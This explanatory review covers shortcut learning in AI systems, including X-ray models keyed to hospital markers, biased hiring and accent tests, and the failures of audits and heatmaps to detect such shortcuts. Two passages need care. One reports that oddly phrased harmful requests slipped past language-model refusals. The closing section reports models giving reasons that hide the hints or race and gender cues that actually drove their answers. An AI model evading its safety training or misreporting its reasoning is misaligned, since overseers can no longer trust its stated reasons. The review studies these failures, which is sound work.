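The X-ray model that relies on a hospital's marker has a real counterpart. Shortcuts are best documented in medicine, partly because doctors can usually establish whether a patient was ill, whereas nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The algorithm that predicted cost instead of need was widely used, but most of the other medical evidence comes from tests on stored images that didn't affect any patient's care. The evidence about hiring and public benefits includes systems in use, but it is often unclear whether those models relied on an incorrect correlation.

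| System | What it relied on, or may have relied on | Link to a protected attribute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detection | The hospital that took the X-ray | None shown | Laboratory |
| Hip fracture detection | Patient traits, scanner, hospital routines | Partly age and sex themselves | Laboratory |
| Collapsed lung detection | Chest drains | None | Laboratory |
| COVID-19 detection | Traces of where the image came from | None for text markers; age in some datasets | Laboratory |
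| Diet "prediction" from knee X-rays | Probably clinic, sex and race | Mixed | Laboratory |
| Video interviews | A bookshelf in the background | None | Reporters' test of a commercial tool |
| Dutch student grant checks | Type of education, age, distance from parents | Age itself, and proxies for migration background | Harm in use |
| Résumé screening by language models | The style of machine-written text | Unclear | Laboratory |
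| Speech models | Accent | Proxy for national or ethnic origin | Laboratory |
| Game-based hiring tests | Unknown features of how people play | Proxy for race in some jobs; unclear whether it is a shortcut | Disparities in use |
| Vision-language models | Irrelevant parts of a scene | None apparent | Laboratory |
| Language models | Sentence patterns | None apparent | Laboratory |

### Early cases in medicine

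The pneumonia case comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from some of the institutions and tested them on images from the same places and elsewhere.

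They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two institutions, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861. Networks could also identify which of the two institutions an image came from more than 99.9% of the time.

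To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates mattered, the researchers drew some samples in which both institutions had the same rate and others in which one had ten times the rate of the other. The uneven samples made the networks more accurate on images from those two institutions, but not on images from Indiana.

The shortcut probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the three institutions also treat different kinds of patients and labeled pneumonia in different ways. Performance at an outside hospital was significantly worse in only three of five comparisons. The screening task was simulated, so the study shows only how such a model could affect patients. A patient with pneumonia at a hospital where the disease is rare would tend to get too low a score, whatever their sex or ethnicity.

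Some of the same researchers then trained a network to detect hip fractures, using 17,587 X-rays (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019, *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*). It performed moderately well, with an AUC of 0.78. When they tested it on a set in which fractures were equally common among patients with different traits, such as age and sex, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also balanced hospital variables, such as the type of scanner and whether a doctor had marked the X-ray as a priority, it fell to 0.52, which is no better than guessing. The network had apparently learned very little about fractures themselves.

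Later papers sometimes exaggerate this result. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a case of the scanner predicting fractures with perfect accuracy, but the perfect score was for identifying the scanner model from the image. A network that recognises the scanner can use it as a clue, but the scanner was far from a perfect predictor of who had a fracture.

Some of the clues, such as age, do help predict fractures, because older people break their hips more often. But the doctor already knows the patient's age. If the score mostly reflects age and the doctor treats it as separate evidence about the bone, the doctor counts age twice, and a young patient with a fracture may get a falsely reassuring result.

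Chest drains are a simpler case. A drain is a tube that doctors insert to release air trapped around a collapsed lung, a condition called pneumothorax. Many pneumothorax images in public collections show patients already treated with one. In 2020 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported that a model with an overall AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) note in *Mask of Truth* that another research group has also shown the effect of drains.

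This shortcut is unrelated to any protected attribute, but it fails the patients who most need the model. A patient who has just arrived at the emergency department might need it to detect a collapsed lung, but one with a chest drain does not, because doctors have already found the problem.

The COVID-19 pandemic produced many more examples, because researchers were in a hurry and had few images. They often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks on such combinations and found that the networks' AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the same collections but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. The networks responded to features such as the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing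 Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* cites the study as evidence that high accuracy can hide the use of the wrong cues.

In some datasets the shortcut was a protected attribute, such as age. Roberts and colleagues noted in a 2021 review that several teams had used X-rays of children aged one to five as their examples of people without COVID-19. A network could do well on such data by telling adults from children. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that very few of the many models from the pandemic performed well in real-world clinical tests.

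Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained a network to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer. Knees contain no information about either, but the network's AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* discusses this result alongside neural networks' ability to find chance patterns in random numbers, and says the task should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding.

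A common cause is probably a better explanation than chance. The X-rays came from clinics in different parts of the United States, and networks could tell from an image which clinic had taken it, as well as the patient's sex and race. Diet varies with all of these, so the network could have predicted beer drinking from them, much as one can predict income from a postcode. Nobody would use such a model, but a researcher who trained a similar one to predict a disease might believe it had found a new sign of illness in the bone.

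### Current medical models

More recent tests suggest that the problem persists. Sourget and colleagues trained a standard type of network to detect five conditions, using 93,203 chest X-rays from the public collection PadChest. They also trained networks on altered copies of the images. In one version, they removed a rectangle containing the lungs, which should have left little to learn about pneumonia.

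Networks trained and tested on these images still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition, with pneumonia the lowest. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the angle of the X-ray had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia, so the borders of the images must have contained other clues.

For all five conditions, networks trained on complete X-rays did better on images without lungs than on images that showed only the lungs. With only the lungs visible, the results for three of the conditions were close to chance or worse.

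These results could have explanations other than incorrect correlations. Fluid collects around the lungs, and an enlarged heart lies between them, so real signs of disease can be outside the lungs' outline. Consistent with this, performance improved a lot when the researchers showed the network the whole rectangle around the lungs instead of only the area inside their outline. A network trained on complete images may also do badly on cut-out lungs because they look so unlike its training images. But these explanations don't account well for the pneumonia results, where the AUC stayed above chance until the researchers had covered the entire image.

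The study did not identify the clues, so nobody knows whether they were related to protected attributes. Birth year, sex and the angle of the X-ray together predicted all five conditions better than chance, so the clues could include demographic information.

Sourget and colleagues got a more reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose by looking at the optic disc at the back of the eye. They used 1,345 photographs. Networks given only the disc had an AUC of 0.78, while networks given everything except the disc had an AUC of 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the area removed. This is roughly what one would expect from networks that use the right part of the image.

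Even so, the networks seemed to use the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only the glaucoma images, the AUC rose to 1. A healthy person with a naturally large disc might therefore get a false alarm.

Models sometimes use one disease as a shortcut for predicting another. *RoentMod* describes a tool that edits a normal chest X-ray so that it appears to show a chosen condition. When its developers gave the edited images to existing models that check for many conditions at once, adding one disease also raised the predicted probability of others. The models have probably learned that certain diseases tend to occur together, which is often true but could lead a model to report a second illness that a patient doesn't have. This shortcut may not explain the whole effect, because different diseases can look similar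 on an X-ray and the tool may change more than its users intend.

Cajas and colleagues found traces of patients' sex, age and race in the internal representations of several current chest X-ray models. This shows that the models could use demographics as a shortcut, but not that their diagnoses depend on them.

### Interviews, grants and résumés

In 2021, reporters from Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, tested a commercial tool that rates job applicants' personalities from short videos. When they edited a video to add a bookshelf behind the speaker, the scores changed, although the speaker's words and behaviour were the same. Glasses and a headscarf also changed the scores of an actress who repeated the same answers.

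A headscarf can be a proxy for religion, but the bookshelf is unconnected to any protected attribute. A company that checked only for religious bias could therefore correct how its system responds to the headscarf without correcting how it responds to the bookshelf.

Whether the bookshelf is an incorrect correlation depends partly on what the tool is trained to predict. If it learns from other people's impressions of the speakers, a bookshelf may predict those impressions well, because people may think that someone with many books is more open to new ideas. The tool's scores would then match first impressions but be misleading as measures of personality. The reporters tested only a small number of videos and did not identify anyone who had lost a job because of the furniture in their video.

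The Dutch student grant checks are the clearest case of a deployed system causing harm. But people chose the risk factors, so the case shows what happens when an organisation acts on untested correlations, not how a model learns them.

Many employers now use language models to read résumés, and many applicants use them to write résumés. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested what happens when the same model does both. They found that language models tended to prefer résumés they had written to those written by people, even when the content was of similar quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

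The style of a résumé is irrelevant to most jobs, so a preference for one style meets the relevance part of the definition of an incorrect correlation. It is less typical than the other cases because nobody trained the models on records that linked a particular style to good employees. The link to protected attributes is unclear. If older applicants use language models less often, for instance, the preference would disadvantage them as a group, but the experiment did not test this. The experiment was also a simulation, so it does not show how many real applicants have lost interviews.

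### Accents and faces

An accent often indicates where someone comes from, so a model that gives worse answers to people with certain accents may be using accent as a proxy for national or ethnic origin. This matters more as companies build models that process audio directly instead of a transcript.

The effects in recent laboratory tests are uneven. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much such models' responses varied with the speaker's accent in five tasks. On recordings of 24 speakers with different first languages, the average difference was 8.25 on the study's scale when the models gave advice, but 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. The models with the most accent bias on these recordings also tended to have the most on a separate collection, so the results were not limited to one set of speakers.

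*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found that accent bias affected how helpful the advice was rather than how polite it was. When the researchers compared pairs of responses for respectfulness, 88% were ties. In one model, LFM2-Audio, helpfulness was 0.59 points lower for the Eastern European accent than for the southern British one.

The evidence was weaker across the models as a whole. The researchers had another language model pick the worst response in each of 238 groups. It chose the response to the Eastern European accent 52 times and the response to the Chinese accent 45 times. With six accents, chance would give about 40 each, and none of the accents differed significantly from mainstream American English.

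Models can also report an accent that the speaker doesn't have. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues paired identical recordings of native speakers with pictures of different people. In the English-language tests, most of the commercial models they studied reported a non-native accent when the picture showed an Asian person. The shortcut here is apparent race itself. A model used to grade spoken English could mark down a native speaker because of her face, even though nothing in the recording justified the lower grade.

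### Hiring games and systemic rejection

The largest study of hiring algorithms in use found clear racial disparities but did not establish what caused them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022. All 156 employers used pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability, altruism and willingness to take risks.

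For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in a job from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections because each position received an average of 2,404 applications, far too many for people to read.

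This method could easily pick up incorrect correlations. The label records whether someone resembles the current staff, not whether they would do the job well, and 50 people is a small sample. Suppose that half of all people have a certain habit of play that has nothing to do with the job. The chance that at least 33 of 50 employees share it is about 1.6%. If the games record 200 such habits, about three will appear to distinguish employees from everyone else. But Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the game results predict performance, so it is unknown whether the models relied on such coincidences.

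American employment law tests for "adverse impact" with the "four-fifths rule". A hiring process deserves scrutiny if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions together, pymetrics passed this test. Its models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

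However, American guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and the results for individual jobs looked worse. The table covers positions for which at least 30 applicants reported their race.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
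| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-selected group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The true numbers are probably higher, since most applicants did not report their race. Stanford HAI's public summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, mistakenly gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, when they are shares of applications. It also says that the tools "increase racial bias", but the study did not show this because it did not compare the models with human recruiters filling the same jobs.

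The models used only game results, and pymetrics tries to remove racial disparities during training. In some positions, then, features of how people played must have acted as proxies for race. These features were also shortcuts if they were irrelevant to the job.

The study, which Creel co-wrote, also provides some evidence for Creel and Hellman's argument about many decision-makers using the same rule. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. Among those who applied to ten, 4% were not recommended for any. If each application had a separate 41.8% chance of rejection, independent of the others, only about 3% of people would have been rejected for all four positions and about one in 6,000 for all ten.

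That simple calculation ignores that some positions are more selective than others. Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculated a baseline from each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rates were still significantly higher. They also analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs, but it suggests that not all hiring produces correlated rejections.

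One reason for the correlation is that applicants can play the games only once every 330 days. Someone who plays badly because of a headache will carry the same results into every application for most of a year. Also, 42 of the models served more than one employer, so an applicant could get the same score twice from two seemingly separate assessments.

Someone who would be bad at ten jobs should be rejected from all ten, so correlated rejections don't prove that anyone was misjudged. To see whether some people would be rejected by every model, the researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants for positions they had not applied to. They obtained results for 939 people and 495 models, and every person got a recommendation from at least 52 models.

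Those people would still have had to apply widely. In a simulation where they applied to jobs that attracted similar applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. They would have needed only ten if the decisions had been independent.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether sharing an algorithm excludes more people. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90 different ones. The paper also argues that a single algorithm is more likely to be biased against a particular group than many algorithms are to all share that bias, but that many algorithms can exclude the group's members in other ways.

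This is a good reason not to blame shared algorithms for unemployment. But it doesn't help the ten people left over if a coincidence in the data excluded them and would exclude them again in the next round of applications. The pymetrics data cannot show how often that happens, because they record who passed the first stage of screening, not who eventually found work, and most applicants appear only once.

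### General-purpose models

Most of the systems described so far do one job. Vision-language models answer questions about images more generally, and they learn from enormous and varied collections of data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether that variety makes accidental patterns cancel out.

The researchers began with questions about real images that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. People and models picked out the mistakes that seemed to come from something irrelevant in the scene. For example, a model might report a pedestrian on an empty crossing because photographs of crossings usually contain people. For each of the 124 patterns they confirmed, the researchers generated ten new images with the same misleading feature, bringing the total to 1,364 multiple-choice questions.

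The best of the 15 models tested answered only 37.1% correctly. The researchers deliberately chose patterns that had fooled GPT-4o, so this score does not mean that such models are wrong about most images, but it does show that the patterns mislead other models too. The tests date from 2025, and newer models may do better. Most of the patterns concern objects and scenery, so they would affect whoever happens to be in an unusual setting.

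Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) that language models learn to associate certain grammatical patterns with certain topics. If many geography questions in the training data have the same structure as "Where is Paris located?", a model may treat that structure as a sign that a question is about geography. It may then answer "France" to nonsense with the same structure, such as "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

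The reverse is a more practical problem, where someone asks a sensible question in a form that the model associates with another topic. In models the researchers trained themselves, answers got considerably worse when the wording did not match the usual pattern for the topic. They found signs of this in existing models, including GPT-4o, and showed that it could also weaken safety training. Harmful requests in an unexpected grammatical form sometimes got past a model's refusals.

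The study did not look at who tends to phrase questions unusually. People writing in a second language may do so, which would make sentence structure partly a proxy for national origin. But people who write in legal jargon or type in fragments on a phone may also do so, and they share no protected attribute.

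## Why do ordinary tests miss it?

The network that used the hospital as a clue to pneumonia did very well on new X-rays from the two institutions where it was trained, but worse on X-rays from Indiana. Developers who tested it only on data like its training data would not have noticed the problem. Developers can also miss an incorrect correlation when they try a model somewhere new, compare its results for men and women, or look at explanations of its predictions.

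### Held-out data from the same source

The standard test is to set aside some records before training and see how well the model predicts their labels. This catches a model that has only memorised its training cases, but not one that relies on an incorrect correlation, because the held-out records contain the same correlation. If the developer of the X-ray model holds out another 200 patients from the same two hospitals, the metal marker will give the right diagnosis for about 190 of them.

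The test can also lead the developer to choose the wrong model. Developers often train several models and keep the one with the best held-out accuracy. Here they would keep the model that relies on the marker and discard the one that relies on the shadow on the lung, which works elsewhere. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that accuracy stays high during model selection and final evaluation for this reason. Testing more patients from the same hospitals would only measure the misleading accuracy more precisely.

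Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. He was really reacting to the body language of people who knew the answer, so giving him more sums in the same way would not have exposed him.

Some shortcuts barely affect accuracy. A shortcut that changes the diagnosis for ten patients in 1,000 changes accuracy by at most one percentage point, which a developer could easily put down to chance. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports a shortcut with so little effect on accuracy that a standard evaluation might not have revealed it.

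### Average accuracy at a new hospital

A better test uses out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a different source. Models that do better on in-distribution data usually do better on out-of-distribution data as well. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line", because the models lie roughly along a line on a graph of the two accuracies. Many took it as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, because models that became more accurate at the old hospital by relying on its markers should become less accurate at the new one.

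Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the average can hide this kind of failure. The table illustrates this with invented results for two models and 1,000 patients at a new hospital.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the old hospital | 80% | 90% |
| Correct among 770 of the new patients | 600 (78%) | 580 (75%) |
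| Correct among the other 230 | 100 (43%) | 220 (96%) |
| Correct among all 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 800 (80%) |

Model B has the better average at both hospitals but does worse on a group that includes most of the new hospital's patients. Anyone who looked only at the averages would choose Model B.

To look for such groups in real data, the researchers developed a method called OODSelect. It works as follows:

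1. Train many different models on data from the old source.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out data from that source.
3. Run every model on every case from the new source, recording 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Pick a subset size, S, and search for S cases on which the models' accuracy has the most negative correlation with their accuracy at the old source.
5. Calculate the correlation again using models that played no part in the search.

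There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. The search therefore gives each case j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, and gradually adjusts the weights to minimise:

corr(acc_old, acc_new(s)) + λ × (S − Σsⱼ)²

The first term is the correlation between the models' accuracies at the old source and their accuracies on the weighted cases from the new one. The second is a penalty for selecting more or fewer than S cases, and λ sets its strength.

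In the largest experiment on medical images, the researchers trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The training images came from four public collections, and the new images were 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the old images and on the new ones was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000 new images. Models that performed better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including disease of the lining around the lungs and enlargement of the central part of the chest.

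A search through so many images could turn up a meaningless subset, so the researchers ran several controls. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the images that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, so OODSelect was not just picking out difficult cases. The result held with a correlation measure that is less sensitive to outliers. It also held, though less strongly, when the models used to check it had entirely different designs from those used in the search. Choosing the new images that looked least like the old ones did not uncover the negative correlations.

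The size of the subset varied widely between benchmarks. For each benchmark, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Task | Cases from the new source | Largest subset |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormalities in chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumours in tissue images, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
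| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tumours in tissue images, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Animals photographed by automatic cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The usual pattern mostly held for PACS, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons had to recognise sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the published abstract that accuracy on the line "can be" a result of averaging, which fits these mixed findings.

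Descriptions of the study for the public make stronger claims. In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article from MIT's computer science department, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A correlation of −0.60 means that the models with better overall results tended to do worse on the subset, but not that the best model came last or that the differences were large. In the invented example, Model B is only three percentage points worse than Model A for the 770 patients.

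The correlation also doesn't identify the cause. Shortcuts are a likely explanation, but the hospitals might have labelled borderline X-rays differently. A model that had learned the old hospitals' labelling habits especially well would then appear to make more mistakes at the new one. The researchers ruled out random labelling errors, but a consistent difference in habits would be harder to exclude. They also found that the subset differed from the full set in sex, race and the presence of medical devices, but didn't establish which features the models relied on.

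A hospital choosing between three products could not use OODSelect in this form, because the method needs hundreds or thousands of models. The researchers have published the subsets they found, so developers can at least test new models on them.

### Success at one new source may not carry over

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested whether a language model that passes one out-of-distribution test has learned the task properly and will pass others. They trained each model on one of two collections of sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence implies another, then tested it on seven other collections.

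Better models tend to do better on everything, so the researchers first predicted each out-of-distribution score from the model's in-distribution score. They checked whether models that beat the prediction on one test also beat it on another. For some pairs of tests they did, but for others they tended to do worse than predicted. The correlation between the same two tests could even be positive for one model and negative for another.

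One version of a model called OPT scored 86.0% on one new collection but 49.7% on another, where guessing would have scored 50%. A good result on one collection therefore isn't enough to rule out shortcuts. The experiments covered only one type of task and fairly small, older models trained on no more than 128 examples, so newer systems may be more consistent.

Testing a model somewhere new also requires correct labels from that place, which a hospital may not have. Researchers have therefore developed ways to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled data, for example from how confident its predictions are. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. Most worked well when the new images were artificially corrupted copies of familiar ones, but they generally failed on natural differences, such as new locations or backgrounds. Shortcuts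 may be part of the reason, because a model that relies on a hospital's markers could make equally confident predictions at another hospital that uses the same markers for different patients.

### Audits by race and gender

Audits compare only the groups that someone has named and recorded, so the X-ray model would pass an audit by sex. Software can search for other subgroups with high error rates, but Salaudeen and colleagues point out that many of these tools also depend on recorded attributes. If nobody recorded which marker was in each image, no combination of age, sex and postcode would reliably identify the misdiagnosed patients.

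Recording more attributes also makes the groups too small. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 possible combinations. With 10,000 records, each combination has fewer than ten people on average, which is too few to measure an error rate with any confidence.

Audits can miss bias even against the groups they check for if the test is too unlike real use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen job applicants whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender, and told the models not to discriminate. In a simple test, four open models showed gaps of less than about two percentage points between Black and white applicants.

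The researchers then added ordinary details to the prompt, such as the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11. Across the experiments, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants. The extra details had nothing to do with any applicant's race or gender, so an auditor would have had little reason to vary them.

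An audit's own data can contain incorrect correlations too. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, studied four collections of photographs that researchers use to measure gender bias in vision-language models. A typical test asks a question such as "Is this person selfish?" about many pictures of men and women. The bias score is the difference in how often the model answers yes:

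YGap = P(yes | man) − P(yes | woman)

If the men and women appear in different settings, the model might be responding to the setting. To see how different the settings were, the researchers trained separate programs to guess gender without seeing the person. Programs given only a list of the objects in the picture were right 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the collection, and programs given only the background were right 58% to 66% of the time. Random guessing would have been right half the time.

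The researchers then altered the pictures without changing how people perceived anyone's gender, and measured the relative change in the bias score:

Δ = 100 × |(original score − new score) / original score|

Hiding 10% of the objects changed the bias score of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by an average of 20.1%. Slightly blurring the background changed the same model's score by 166% on one collection but only 8% on another. Changes in lighting, which had little connection with gender in most of the collections, usually had little effect. On one collection, hiding some of the objects also moved another model, Qwen2-VL, from least biased to second most biased.

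These percentages can make small changes look large. If a score rises from 0.01 to 0.02, Δ is 100%, although the gap has grown by only one percentage point. The researchers left out scores below 0.005 for this reason, but small gaps above that cutoff can still produce large percentages.

It is also debatable whether the original scores were wrong. If a model rates people in kitchens as less suited to management, and women appear in kitchens more often, the kitchen acts as a proxy for gender and women are still worse off. The benchmark would be a misleading measure of how the model responds to gender itself, but it might correctly measure the disadvantage to women in pictures like these. If users' photographs had different backgrounds, though, the score would be a poor measure of both.

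Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can create a benchmark without such correlations, so they recommend reporting Δ alongside the bias score. They suggest that a model with a bias score of 0.05 and an average Δ of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a score of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%. They also propose a combined score, bias × (1 + αΔ), in which α sets how much stability matters. The more stable of these two models gets the lower combined score only if α is greater than 2, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give stability.

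### Heatmaps and other explanations

Explanation tools seem better suited to the problem, because they are supposed to show what a model relies on. The best-known ones produce heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. If a heatmap for the X-ray model highlighted the metal marker, a doctor could see that something was wrong.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people could find a shortcut this way without knowing about it in advance. They trained models on hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images for a particular label. They counted a model as relying on the added signal if putting it in other images changed the prediction to that label more than 85% of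 the time. For normal models, which they trained for comparison, the figure was below 10%.

The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, concept scores, and a method that finds the training images that most influenced a prediction. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on an idea the user has defined, such as "stripes". Heatmaps and concept scores could reveal the tag and the stripes if the user already suspected them and knew which images to check. They were much less effective for the blur.

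Heatmaps also raised false alarms, often highlighting the tag even when the model did not rely on it, perhaps because a tag is conspicuous. A developer who trusted these maps might waste time correcting a problem the model did not have. Concept scores made this mistake less often.

The researchers then asked 200 people to judge models that recognised dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told some participants, but not others, that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

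| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Model with a shortcut, no warning | Model with a shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty models one point lower than the normal ones, so the explanations may have made them a little suspicious. But no method led participants to clearly reject the faulty models. With a warning, only those who saw concept scores clearly rejected them.

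Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that Adebayo and colleagues' statistical measures are hard to interpret. Those measures mostly compared how similar explanations from normal and faulty models were. When Cardozo and colleagues applied versions of them to heatmaps of pure noise, they got similarity scores of at least 0.965, nearly the same as for ideal heatmaps. This criticism does not affect the 200-participant study, which did not use those measures.

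Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different test that replaces the person with a computer program. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means the explanations contain no useful information.

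All three kinds of explanation scored above 0.5. On one set of simple computer-generated shapes, the classifier identified faulty models from their heatmaps 98.7% to 100% of the time. It did almost as well with images that lacked the planted signal and belonged to an unrelated category, where a person would see nothing unusual in the heatmap.

Explanations can therefore contain information about a shortcut that people don't notice. But the classifier had learned from 140 models, and the researchers knew which of them relied on the signal. A developer with a single model and an unknown shortcut has no such set of models to train a classifier on. The experiment also used much simpler images than X-rays.

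More recent work has tried to make patterns in explanations easier for people to see. A model may not use a shortcut on every image, and the shortcut may appear in different places, so a few heatmaps can easily miss it. *RoentMod* notes that finding shortcuts with heatmaps requires experts to review large sets of them by hand. One solution is to combine explanations from many cases. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) looked for sounds that recurred in explanations of a model's predictions, then had people review the list. This reliably uncovered shortcuts, such as using laughter to predict applause. But the researchers had controlled which shortcuts were in the data, and laughter is easier to recognise and name than a faint difference between two hospitals' scanners would be.

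An explanation can also reassure people when it shouldn't. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased model with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The drop combines the effects of the model and its explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations themselves lowered accuracy. But *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) argues that even accurate explanations can lead people to trust a biased model more than they should, and that adding more information can do the same.

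### Reasons that language models give

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. If a model rejected a loan application because of the applicant's first name, one might hope to find that reason in its chain of thought.

A model's stated reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that when researchers slipped a hint towards a particular answer into a question, models usually chose that answer and gave other reasons for it. In one example, a model invented several steps of arithmetic that led to the suggested number. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained to reason mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time when they relied on them. It adds that these models are still more faithful than others, though far from perfect.

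The same thing happens in hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks found no references to race or gender in models' reasoning in tests where these had affected who got an interview. They also looked closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signs of race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. They suggest that reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems that a model can only solve step by step. But when screening résumés, a model can easily find plausible reasons to accept or reject almost anyone.

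Reading a model's reasoning for signs of prejudice is a poor substitute for checking its decisions. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five language models. In most cases, the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was below 0.6. Even at 0.6, bias in one would account for only 36% of the variation in the other.

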